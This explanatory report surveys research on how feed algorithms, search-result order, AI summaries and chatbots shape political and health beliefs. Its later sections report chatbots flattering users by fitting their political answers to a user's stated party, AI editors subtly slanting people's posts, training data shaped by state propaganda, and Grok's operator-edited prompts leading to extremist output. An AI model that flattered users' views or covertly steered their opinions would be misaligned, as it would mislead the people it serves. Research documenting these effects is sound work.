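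The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) concludes that even small changes to a ranking can affect beliefs. They clearly can in this setting, but participants gave their second answer straight after reading, on topics where three short arguments may have been most of the information they had that day. The experiment is better evidence about which rankings help or harm than about how much difference they would make on Facebook. An operator that wanted to rank posts by their effect on accuracy would also need a way to predict that effect, and someone would have to decide who judges accuracy.

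### Comparing the experiments

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Platform and length | Change to the feed | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Algorithm off | None detected on polarization, knowledge or turnout |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Algorithm on | Views on policy and news 0.12 s.d. more conservative; no change in partisanship or affective polarization |
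| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 10 days | Hostile posts moved down or up | Other party's supporters rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 months | Five new rankings | Affective polarization down 0.027 s.d. |
| Liu and colleagues | Experiments with YouTube recommendations, short-term | "Filter-bubble" recommendations | Limited |
| University of Copenhagen | Three-post feeds, before and after | Five ways of choosing posts | Beliefs more or less polarized and accurate, depending on the ranking |

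Much of the conflict between the experiments disappears when comparing the same change to the feed. Switching people from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one changed neither political attitudes nor affective polarization, on Meta's platforms or on X. The shift to the right on X appeared only when people turned the algorithm on, which Guess and colleagues did not test. That shift was in opinions about current events, which are probably easier to change than feelings about a party in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

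The direction of the switch is the best-supported explanation for the difference, because it mattered within a single experiment, where the platform, period and questions were the same. The evidence is still not conclusive, because people chose their own starting feed. A better test would give some new users an algorithmic feed and others a chronological one from their first day on a platform. Meta and X could easily do this, but an outsider would struggle to find enough people just as they join.

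Switching people to a chronological feed also doesn't change affective polarization, but moving hostile posts does. A likely reason is that a chronological feed makes several changes at once, and these may cancel out. On Facebook it halved uncivil content, which should have calmed people, but increased content from untrustworthy sources, which may have done the opposite. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. They also chose people who saw a fair amount of political content, while the Meta experiments included many who saw little.

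The amount of politics on each platform probably matters too. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political. On Facebook, links to political news made up 3.9% of what US adults saw during the 2020 election, according to one of the sister studies that Iyer summarises. The Facebook figure is based on a much narrower definition, which excludes political posts without a link, but the gap is so wide that changing the feed there must have altered the political content people saw far less than on X.

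The length of the experiments explains little of the difference in their results. The ten-day experiment found an effect, the three-month one did not, and the six-month one found a tiny effect. If influence built up over time, the longer experiments would have found larger effects. But the longer studies changed different things, and none lasted nearly as long as most people have used these feeds.

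Experiments in which people leave a platform are consistent with this. Gauthier and colleagues note that polarization fell when researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018. Deactivation before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump slightly, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts and groups they have followed or joined, while switching to a chronological feed does not.

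### Effects on people who post and on the public as a whole

All of these experiments compare one group of individuals with another, so they cannot detect any effect that the algorithm has equally on both groups.

Comparing people who use algorithmic and chronological feeds can miss the algorithm's effect on what both groups read. Suppose Ana notices that a calm complaint about her late bus gets two replies and a furious one gets fifty. She starts to write furious posts, and so do thousands of others. Ben sees them in his algorithmic feed, and his sister, who follows Ana, sees them in her chronological one. Both come to think the city is falling apart. A researcher who compares the two finds no difference and reports that the algorithm has no effect, although it has changed both their beliefs.

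Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has neglected how feeds change what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information changes for everyone. In his view, the null result on Facebook and the positive one on X are both compatible with serious harm, because the research behind them didn't measure the supply. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, had made a related argument about the Meta studies, calling the audience's influence on producers by far the largest effect.

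The argument is plausible, and there is some evidence for its first step. Stray and colleagues cite theory and observations suggesting that creators adapt to ranking, and they expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone than they did in the experiment. They also cite experiments in which people who had become less polarized then liked and shared posts that were less polarizing. But Clementson's article is a commentary and reports no measurements of its own. Because experiments on individuals cannot detect the proposed effect, they cannot refute it either, which makes it easy to overstate. Politicians and newspapers were provoking people for attention long before anyone ranked a feed, so anyone who blames the algorithm for today's angry posts has to show that there would be fewer of them without it.

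*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a small-scale experiment in which the ranking kept updating in response to what participants did. One version ranked content only by clicks and was the same for everyone. The other was personalized and gave a large bonus to content that people had highlighted. With the personalized version, people consumed more extreme material, and audiences became more polarized on every topic except gender. Participants didn't write the material, so the experiment measures how an audience's reactions affect what it sees next, but not how they affect what gets written.

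A feed may also influence people who never open it. Belén Laspra, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that journalists and politicians use X heavily and bring what they find there into newspapers and debates. If the algorithm leads a few hundred reporters to think that everyone is talking about a subject, they will cover it on the evening news, and people in both groups of an experiment will see it. The estimate of 0.012 s.d. for the average American would then be too low, because it assumed that nobody outside X changed their opinions.

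To measure such effects, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities and compare them with communities where it stayed the same. Cities might work if residents mostly saw posts from people nearby, but on X they often don't. Users in different countries see fewer of each other's posts, but there are few countries to compare, and each has its own elections and scandals that also affect opinions. Only a platform's operator can change the feed for an entire country, as X did in Brazil in August 2026, and operators rarely choose the country at random.

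## Search order and AI summaries

Search pages are easier to experiment on than feeds. A researcher can build a mock results page without Google's help, show each group of visitors the same links in a different order, and then ask everyone the same questions.

A search page can sway a reader through the order of its links and through an AI summary. Link order affects which sources people open, because of position bias, but it doesn't change the sources themselves. The model that writes a summary picks the sources, the points and the wording, and a reader who stops there never sees the originals.

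### The same 30 pages in a different order

The psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied values on X) and Ronald Robertson began this line of research in 2015 with *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. They asked Americans who knew almost nothing about Australian politics to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in 2010. Participants read short biographies and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real web pages before answering the same questions again.

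Everyone could open the same pages. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard at the top of the results and those favouring Abbott at the bottom, a second group saw the reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. In three of the experiments, the researchers disguised the slant by moving one page favouring the other candidate up to third or fourth place. For the fifth experiment, they recruited undecided voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, which had three main candidates.

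| Participants | Rise in the favoured candidate's votes | Rise as a share of all voters in the slanted groups | Showed signs of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 in San Diego, no disguise | 48.4% | 22 points | 25% |
| 102 in San Diego, opposing page in fourth place | 63.3% | 28 points | 15% |
| 102 in San Diego, opposing page in third place | 36.7% | 16 points | 0% |
| 2,100 across the US, opposing page in third place | 37.1% | 19 points | 8.6% |
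| 2,150 voters in India | 10.6% | 4 points | 0.5% |

The large US experiment is the easiest to interpret. After searching, 70% of people who saw the pro-Gillard order said they would vote for her, compared with 54% who saw the neutral order and 33% who saw the pro-Abbott order.

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, offers an explanation. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the right answer is reliably at the top. People learn to trust the top result, and they keep trusting it when they ask a question that has no single right answer.

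### How large the effect is

Epstein and Robertson's summary of their results, that slanted rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more", spread widely. Katharina Zweig thinks it strongly exaggerates the effect. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects first to the way they measured it:

vote manipulation power = (votes for the favoured candidate after − votes before) ÷ votes before

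In the large US experiment, votes for the favoured candidates rose 37%, from 701 before the search to 961 after it. There were 260 extra votes among 1,400 people, so the net change was 19% of voters. Epstein and Robertson at one point describe their measure, the percentage increase, as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which makes the effect sound about twice as large as it was.

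Zweig also rejects their formula for estimating the largest winning margin a search engine could overturn. But the formula works in a two-candidate race if undecided voters start out evenly split. Each voter who switches moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the margin changes by twice the share of people who switch. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and a slanted ranking raises the favoured candidate's votes among them by 25%, the margin moves by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2 percentage points.

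Her criticism of the two best-known figures is harder to answer. The 20% figure comes from the study in India, where the measured rise was 10.6%. It reached 19.8% only after the researchers removed 56 people who had turned against the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search company could avoid showing slanted results to such voters. Epstein has also said that rankings can shift up to 80% of voters in some groups. That figure comes from moderate Republicans in the large US experiment. The researchers examined so many subgroups that it could easily be a chance result.

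The Indian result is the best guide to a real election, because participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10, compared with less than 2 among the Americans. Depending on the candidate, 2% to 4% of all voters in the group switched to the one favored by the slanted order. That is much less than 20%, but it could still decide a close race.

### Replications and warning labels

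Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), with 3,600 people, most of them American, and the two main candidates in Britain's 2015 election. The favoured candidate's votes rose by 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. A banner warning that the page favoured a named candidate reduced the rise to 22.1%. Adding a label to each link to show which candidate it favoured reduced the rise to 13.8%, and people opened more of the lower results.

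Only an order that alternated between the two candidates removed the effect completely, which is almost true by definition because such an order favours neither. A search engine that used this order would still need a way to determine which candidate each page supports and how many places to give a candidate with few good pages.

The percentages in the table for people who noticed the slant are minimums. Epstein and Robertson asked whether anything about the results "bothered" participants, and counted only those who then used words such as "biased" or "skewed". Someone who saw the slant and didn't mind it would count as unaware. Even when the banner told people outright that the results were slanted, only 21.5% were counted as having noticed, up from 8.1% without it. Epstein and Robertson avoided a direct question because it might have put the idea into people's heads, and they acknowledge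 that they probably missed some who noticed.

People who noticed were not necessarily better protected. Without a warning, the favoured candidate's votes rose by 67.9% among those who noticed and 36.8% among the rest. With the banner, they rose by 16.7% and 23.6% respectively. Noticing was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain these results. For example, those who noticed may have read more closely.

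*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a 2024 replication by Epstein's group, extended the work beyond elections and cites 15 earlier papers as full or partial replications. The effect of order is therefore well established in mock search engines, but it is less clear how much of it would remain outside them.

In the British experiment, participants could not change the search terms, and the instructions told them to do at least some research. They had no newspaper, friend or television debate to contradict what they read. They voted again right after the search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might fade within hours, but they also suspect that months of slanted results would make it stronger. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from the same group, supports this. It reports larger shifts after several exposures to content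 with the same slant.

None of these experiments can show that a real search engine favours a candidate, because the researchers created the slant. Epstein has nevertheless argued in ProMarket that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. That number resembles a figure in the 2015 paper, where nearly 25% of national elections are said to have a winning margin below 3%. The 2015 figure is the share of elections close enough for a search company to swing if it tried and if the laboratory effect held up, not the share that Google swung.

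### What Google showed people and what they chose

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) later studied Google itself in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, which *Nature* published in 2023. They recruited Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections. A browser extension saved the results pages shown to participants, and the researchers also collected the links participants followed and the other sites they visited. According to Northeastern University, the published analysis covers results for 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020.

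The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). They then compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

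The 2020 gap in search results was only slightly larger than the one between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in everything people visited was as large as the one between Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart. Age and search terms accounted for much of the small difference in what Google showed the two groups. In 2020, 7.2% of participants accounted for 90% of the unreliable news opened from Google.

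This is good evidence against the idea that Google traps people in a partisan bubble. It doesn't contradict the ranking experiments, which tested something else. Robertson and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed. They also compared Republicans with Democrats, so a slant that affected everyone equally would not show up in their results, or in the audits of X that used a politically balanced baseline. Quartz reported the researchers' caution that the findings do not fully vindicate Google, since some participants saw highly partisan and unreliable news in their results.

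Robertson's study makes the mock search engine look less like ordinary life. An American choosing between two Australian candidates has no favourite Australian newspaper and no party to defend, and so has little reason to skip the top link. The people in Robertson's study had favourite news sources and parties, and they often opened sources that suited them. A slanted ranking probably has most influence when people search for something they know little about and have no strong feelings on, such as a school board candidate or a new medicine.

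### One page of results, two summaries

Google's results in 2020 did not include the AI summaries that most US adults now see. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* gives an early indication of the effect an answer at the top of the page can have. In this 2022 experiment, researchers put an answer box above slanted search results for some participants. The favoured candidate's votes rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The box may have added little because the results were already slanted, but it did reduce how much people checked, as those who saw it opened 21% fewer results.

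Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested one-sided AI summaries on an otherwise balanced search page. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. The language model GPT-4o had written 100-word summaries of these results, instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Some participants saw a summary at the top of the page, others in the middle, and a control group saw none.

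The effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that chance could explain.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice, compared with no summary | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it, compared with no summary | +0.09* | −0.21 |
| Views on policy, compared with no summary | +0.04* | −0.23 |
| Attitude, summary at the top compared with the middle | +0.10* | −0.17 |

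An effect of 0.25 s.d. would give someone in the middle of the group a more favourable attitude than about 60% of its members. On the researchers' six-point scale, the shift was about 0.4 points. Intentions and policy views moved clearly only when the summary described harms. When Xu and colleagues compared these summaries directly with favourable ones, the difference in their effects could have been due to chance, so the results are not good evidence that warnings persuade people better than praise.

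Everything in the summaries was also in the links. Someone who read "raw milk may help prevent allergies" at the top could find the same claim further down, next to results about the dangers. The change in attitudes therefore came from selection and emphasis. People spent about as long on the page whether or not it had a summary, so the summary probably took up some of the time they would otherwise have spent on the links.

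Summaries about benefits had a larger effect on people who said they knew little about the topic, as slanted rankings had in the election experiments. People who trusted AI more also moved further on several measures. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the page, so the page may have affected their ratings.

The effect is twice the shift of 0.12 s.d. that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks of X's algorithm, but the two are not comparable. Xu and colleagues' participants saw one page and answered questions immediately, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes. The links did not work, the web addresses were invented, and all four topics concerned health. People hold much firmer opinions about abortion or immigration. The researchers also deliberately made every summary one-sided, so the experiment can't show how often real summaries are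 one-sided.

### What a summary changes without anyone intending it

A summary can become one-sided simply because a model has to leave things out. Suppose an article reports that 60 adults who took a supplement slept 12 minutes longer, that the manufacturer paid for the study and that two other studies found no benefit. A model with room for one sentence might write "A study found that the supplement improves sleep." That is true, but it includes only the favorable finding and omits the reasons to doubt it. Caveats are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them.

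AI summaries can also change the tone of a source. When "The council said it had missed the deadline" becomes "The council admitted missing the deadline", a plain statement reads as a confession. Models may also give too much weight to the start of a text, so a summary of a product review that opens with praise for the screen and ends with a broken battery can read as a recommendation. This position bias occurs in the model and affects the wording before the reader sees the summary.

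*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI summaries change a text's tone. Four language models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model labelled each text and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average.

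Most of these changes were mild. In the news interviews, at most 0.1% of summaries turned a positive text into a negative one, and at most 0.7% did the reverse. Changes from negative to neutral were slightly more common than the reverse, so the two partly cancelled out. In the reviews, the changes were mostly toward neutral. Depending on the model, between 6% and 21% of all summaries turned a positive review into a neutral one. Someone who compares products by their review summaries may therefore see smaller differences than the reviewers described.

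The true rate of changed tone could be lower, because a mistake by the labelling model can look like a change. It is also hard for anyone to tell "neutral" from "slightly negative".

The researchers measured how much weight the summaries gave to the start of each text by dividing the text into thirds and comparing the summary's wording with each third. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle. That emphasis may have been appropriate in some cases, since people often put the main point first. One of the more promising remedies was to have the model summarise the beginning, middle and end separately and then join the three summaries.

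The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Phi-3-mini and two small versions of Llama 3, all several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of these changes, but they still have to leave out most of the text when they summarize.

### Tests of news answers

Journalists have tested commercial AI assistants' answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest such test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. One question was whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

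ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that, of more than 3,000 graded answers from AI assistants, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that a fifth of the answers contained invented details or outdated information, and that Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average.

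The assistants had been improving. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in its later test with the EBU. The EBU still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026 when it called for stricter rules on AI companies (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)), although the companies had released newer models by then.

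Broadcasters have a stake in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. Blind grading kept the journalists from favouring one assistant, but they could still have been strict with all of them. The test also counted errors and did not measure slant. An assistant that gets dates wrong at random misinforms people without pushing them in any direction. Missing or false sources matter more for this question, because they make it harder for readers to discover that an answer is one-sided.

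A 2026 test looked at errors that do push in one direction. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

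*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test of six chatbots and four search engines on thirty questions about false claims. The chatbots mostly corrected the claims and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Thirty questions are too few for a precise ranking, but the difference matters because far more Americans see these summaries than get news from a chatbot.

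## Slant in chatbot answers

The chatbots in NPR and NewsGuard's test mostly rejected individual false claims. A slant is harder to catch than a false claim, because an answer can be slanted by what it stresses or leaves out even when every sentence is true. A language model can pick up a slant from its initial training text, later tuning, or the web pages it fetches while answering. An operator can also add one on purpose through the system prompt.

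### How a language model picks up a slant

A model's answers depend on which claims appear in its training text and how often. Suppose 1,000 web pages describe a president's economic plan, and 800 of them copy the government's press release. A model that learns from these pages will tend to repeat the release's description of the plan, and nothing in the training identifies the 800 pages as the work of one author.

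Governments that control the press can supply large amounts of training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Over 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

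OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models for memorised text instead. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

To test whether scripted news changes a chatbot's answers, researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?", but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had a larger effect.

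If state media slants commercial models too, the slant should be strongest in the language of that media. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time.

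Across 37 other countries, models' answers in the national language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. That comparison can't isolate the effect of state media, because people living under censorship may also praise the government in their own posts, which end up in training data too.

Waight and colleagues think governments have so far had this influence without intending it. Some governments now appear to be seeking it. The Russian network Pravda published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to reach human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their data. Such filtering is also a form of operator selection, because someone has to decide which outlets count as propaganda.

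Languages with little text online are the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China's government has persecuted.

The later tuning on ratings is another source of slant. The raters, who may be people or another model, compare pairs of answers, and a slight preference among them can become a strong one in the tuned model. In the standard mathematical description of this tuning,

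odds of answer A after tuning = odds before × (odds that raters prefer A)^(1/β)

where β sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the original model. Suppose a model argues for and against rent control equally often, raters prefer the argument in favour 55% of the time, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds are 55/45, or 1.22, and 1.22 to the tenth power is about 7.4. The tuned model will argue for rent control 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this theoretical end point, but raters who are almost evenly split could still produce a lopsided model.

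Tuning is also the most likely source of the left lean that most tests find in chatbots. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites earlier work in which models started near the political centre and moved left when developers tuned them to follow instructions. Raters may have rewarded left-wing answers unintentionally, by preferring a cautious or inclusive tone that is more common in left-wing writing.

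Many chatbots also search the web and build their answers from what they find. Overall, the AI systems in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) cited state-controlled outlets about as often as those outlets' traffic would predict. But state-controlled outlets got 16.7% of the citations to a country's media when the question was in that country's language, compared with 6.0% when it was in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. This is surely in part because state outlets publish mostly in the national language, but Russian speakers still get the Kremlin's version more often.

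A chatbot can draw on text written by another company's AI. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model of Musk's company xAI, launched in October 2025, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A chatbot that relies on Grokipedia's version may repeat its emphasis to people who have never opened Grokipedia.

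An operator can deliberately slant a chatbot's answers through the search step. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers turned GPT-5.1 into a left-wing or right-wing fact-checker by limiting which news sites it could search and adjusting its instructions.

### Measuring political lean

Most tests give a chatbot a questionnaire written for people. The best known is the Political Compass, which places people on two axes, from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions, based on how much they agree with a list of statements.

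Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Political Compass test and two sets of Pew questions. All six leaned left on all three. On the 293 Pew questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 75% to 82% of the time.

Multiple-choice tests have a known weakness, agreement bias, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives as a reason to use open questions as well. For example, a questionnaire might have 40 left-wing statements and 20 right-wing ones. A model with no political leaning that agrees with 70% of each kind will agree with 28 left-wing statements and disagree with 6 right-wing ones, so 34 of its 60 answers will count as left-wing.

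Few people ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed set of answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found models' leanings can differ strongly between open answers and yes-or-no tests. A model that has to choose between "agree" and "disagree" takes a side, whereas in an open answer it can present both. An open answer can still favor one side by putting its arguments first or giving them more space.

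*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measured the political slant of eight models' answers and found that all eight leaned modestly toward the libertarian left. On economic questions, GPT-4o opened with a left-wing argument 61% of the time and Grok 4 52% of the time, where 50% would be even.

The lean may not carry over to real decisions. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, and the models' answers were closest to those of the left-wing parties. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote. Most agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, which looks like a bias toward the status quo rather than a political lean.

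The referendum result may reflect the model's recall of how the votes went. The prompts gave each vote's title and date, and GPT-5.4 voted with the actual majority 47 times out of 48. Centrist parties in Switzerland are usually on the winning side, so recalling the outcomes would tend to make the model's votes match theirs.

Test results vary most for Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that grouped it with the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play over several turns, seven other models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that chance could explain the difference from zero.

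Results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов*, reported that ordinary chatbots declined to give political advice before the 2026 US election. When testers instead used the API, which lets other software send questions to a model, Grok backed Republicans, GPT backed Democrats, and the two disagreed more than 90% of the time.

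### Bending towards the user

All these tests treat lean as a fixed property of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel challenged that by adding one sentence before each question. On 500 strongly partisan Pew questions, they measured how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats:

| How the question began | Answers closer to Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
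| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

A model that looks left-wing in an ordinary test gives mostly Republican answers to a person who mentions being a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that ordinary tests also implicitly signal who is asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted, 75% of the time, that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Some of the measured left lean could therefore come from models fitting their answers to what they predict such a person wants.

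That explanation is plausible but unproven. A model's stated reason for an answer can differ from what produced the answer. The much larger move to the right is also weak evidence for the explanation, because a model that starts on the left has more room to move right than left.

Stated opinions have a similar effect to party labels. For *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, in which a user stated a belief and then asked about it. Half the prompts stated one belief and half the opposite, so a model that ignored the user's belief would agree with it half the time. The six models tended to adapt their answers to the user's framing, even on questions of fact.

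However, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models adopted the positions of left-leaning users more readily than those of right-leaning ones in reconstructed and simulated online debates. This fits the table above, where progressives got answers from their own side 85% to 93% of the time and conservatives roughly 57% to 86%, although the models had to move much further to reach conservative positions. Retraining the models on different political material substantially changed which users they favoured.

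A chatbot that agrees with each user could leave people surer of what they already think, as a feed of like-minded posts might. This works against a uniform slant, because it pushes people with different views in different directions.

### From an edited post to public opinion

Editing is a good test of whether a model's tendency to bend towards the user's view cancels out its own slant, because the user's text already shows that view. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics without changing the original meaning. They then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the scores before and after editing.

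Edits by Gemma 3, an open model from Google, shifted the posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and most of the other models did much the same. The main analysis covered only edits that left the author on the same side of the issue, so a user might see nothing wrong with them.

A model's stated opinion was only moderately correlated with its slant (0.41). Models were positive about atheism when asked directly but made people's posts more hostile to it, so a questionnaire would have predicted the wrong direction on that topic.

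The researchers measured the tilt in these texts, but they calculated and simulated its effect on a population. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly update their opinions after reading their contacts' posts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' edited posts

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post a fixed fraction of the way towards its own neutral point. Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, λ is 0.3, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The edits raise the average post from 0.40 to 0.43. After people read these posts, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.43, or 0.421. They write their next posts from that position, the AI edits those too, and the average opinion rises to 0.434. After more rounds, it levels off at about 0.457.

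The final shift of 0.057 is nearly twice the tilt of a single edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and gives as much influence as they receive, the multiplier is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × s)

where s is the fraction by which each edit moves a post. With λ at 0.3 and s at 0.1, it is 1.9. With λ at 0.1, it is 4.7, because less stubborn people pass on more of what they read.

The researchers also simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using invented opinions and Gemma's measured tilts. When 60% of users had the AI edit every post about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the tilt of one edit.

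The measured tilt is solid evidence that editing tools slant text, but the population effect remains a prediction, since no real people were shown to change their minds. The multiplier depends on the assumption that people keep moving towards whatever their contacts post, with no newspapers or outside events to pull them back. Few people would run every post through an AI, and LinkedIn dropped its tool for improving posts in 2026 after offering it for more than two years.

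### Grok's instructions

Retraining a model can take months, but an operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. The purpose of a rewrite is often harmless. For example, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage about US export controls from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The controls had arisen after the model's training, and the passage told the model to confirm the facts and give a fair account without sharing personal opinions.

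Grok, xAI's chatbot, has the best-documented history of political instructions. In February 2025, users found that an instruction had briefly stopped it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

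The changes that summer were harder to blame on a single employee. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in the US tends to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 6 July, Grok's prompt included an instruction to be "politically incorrect". Grok soon praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the instruction, but restored it on 15 July.

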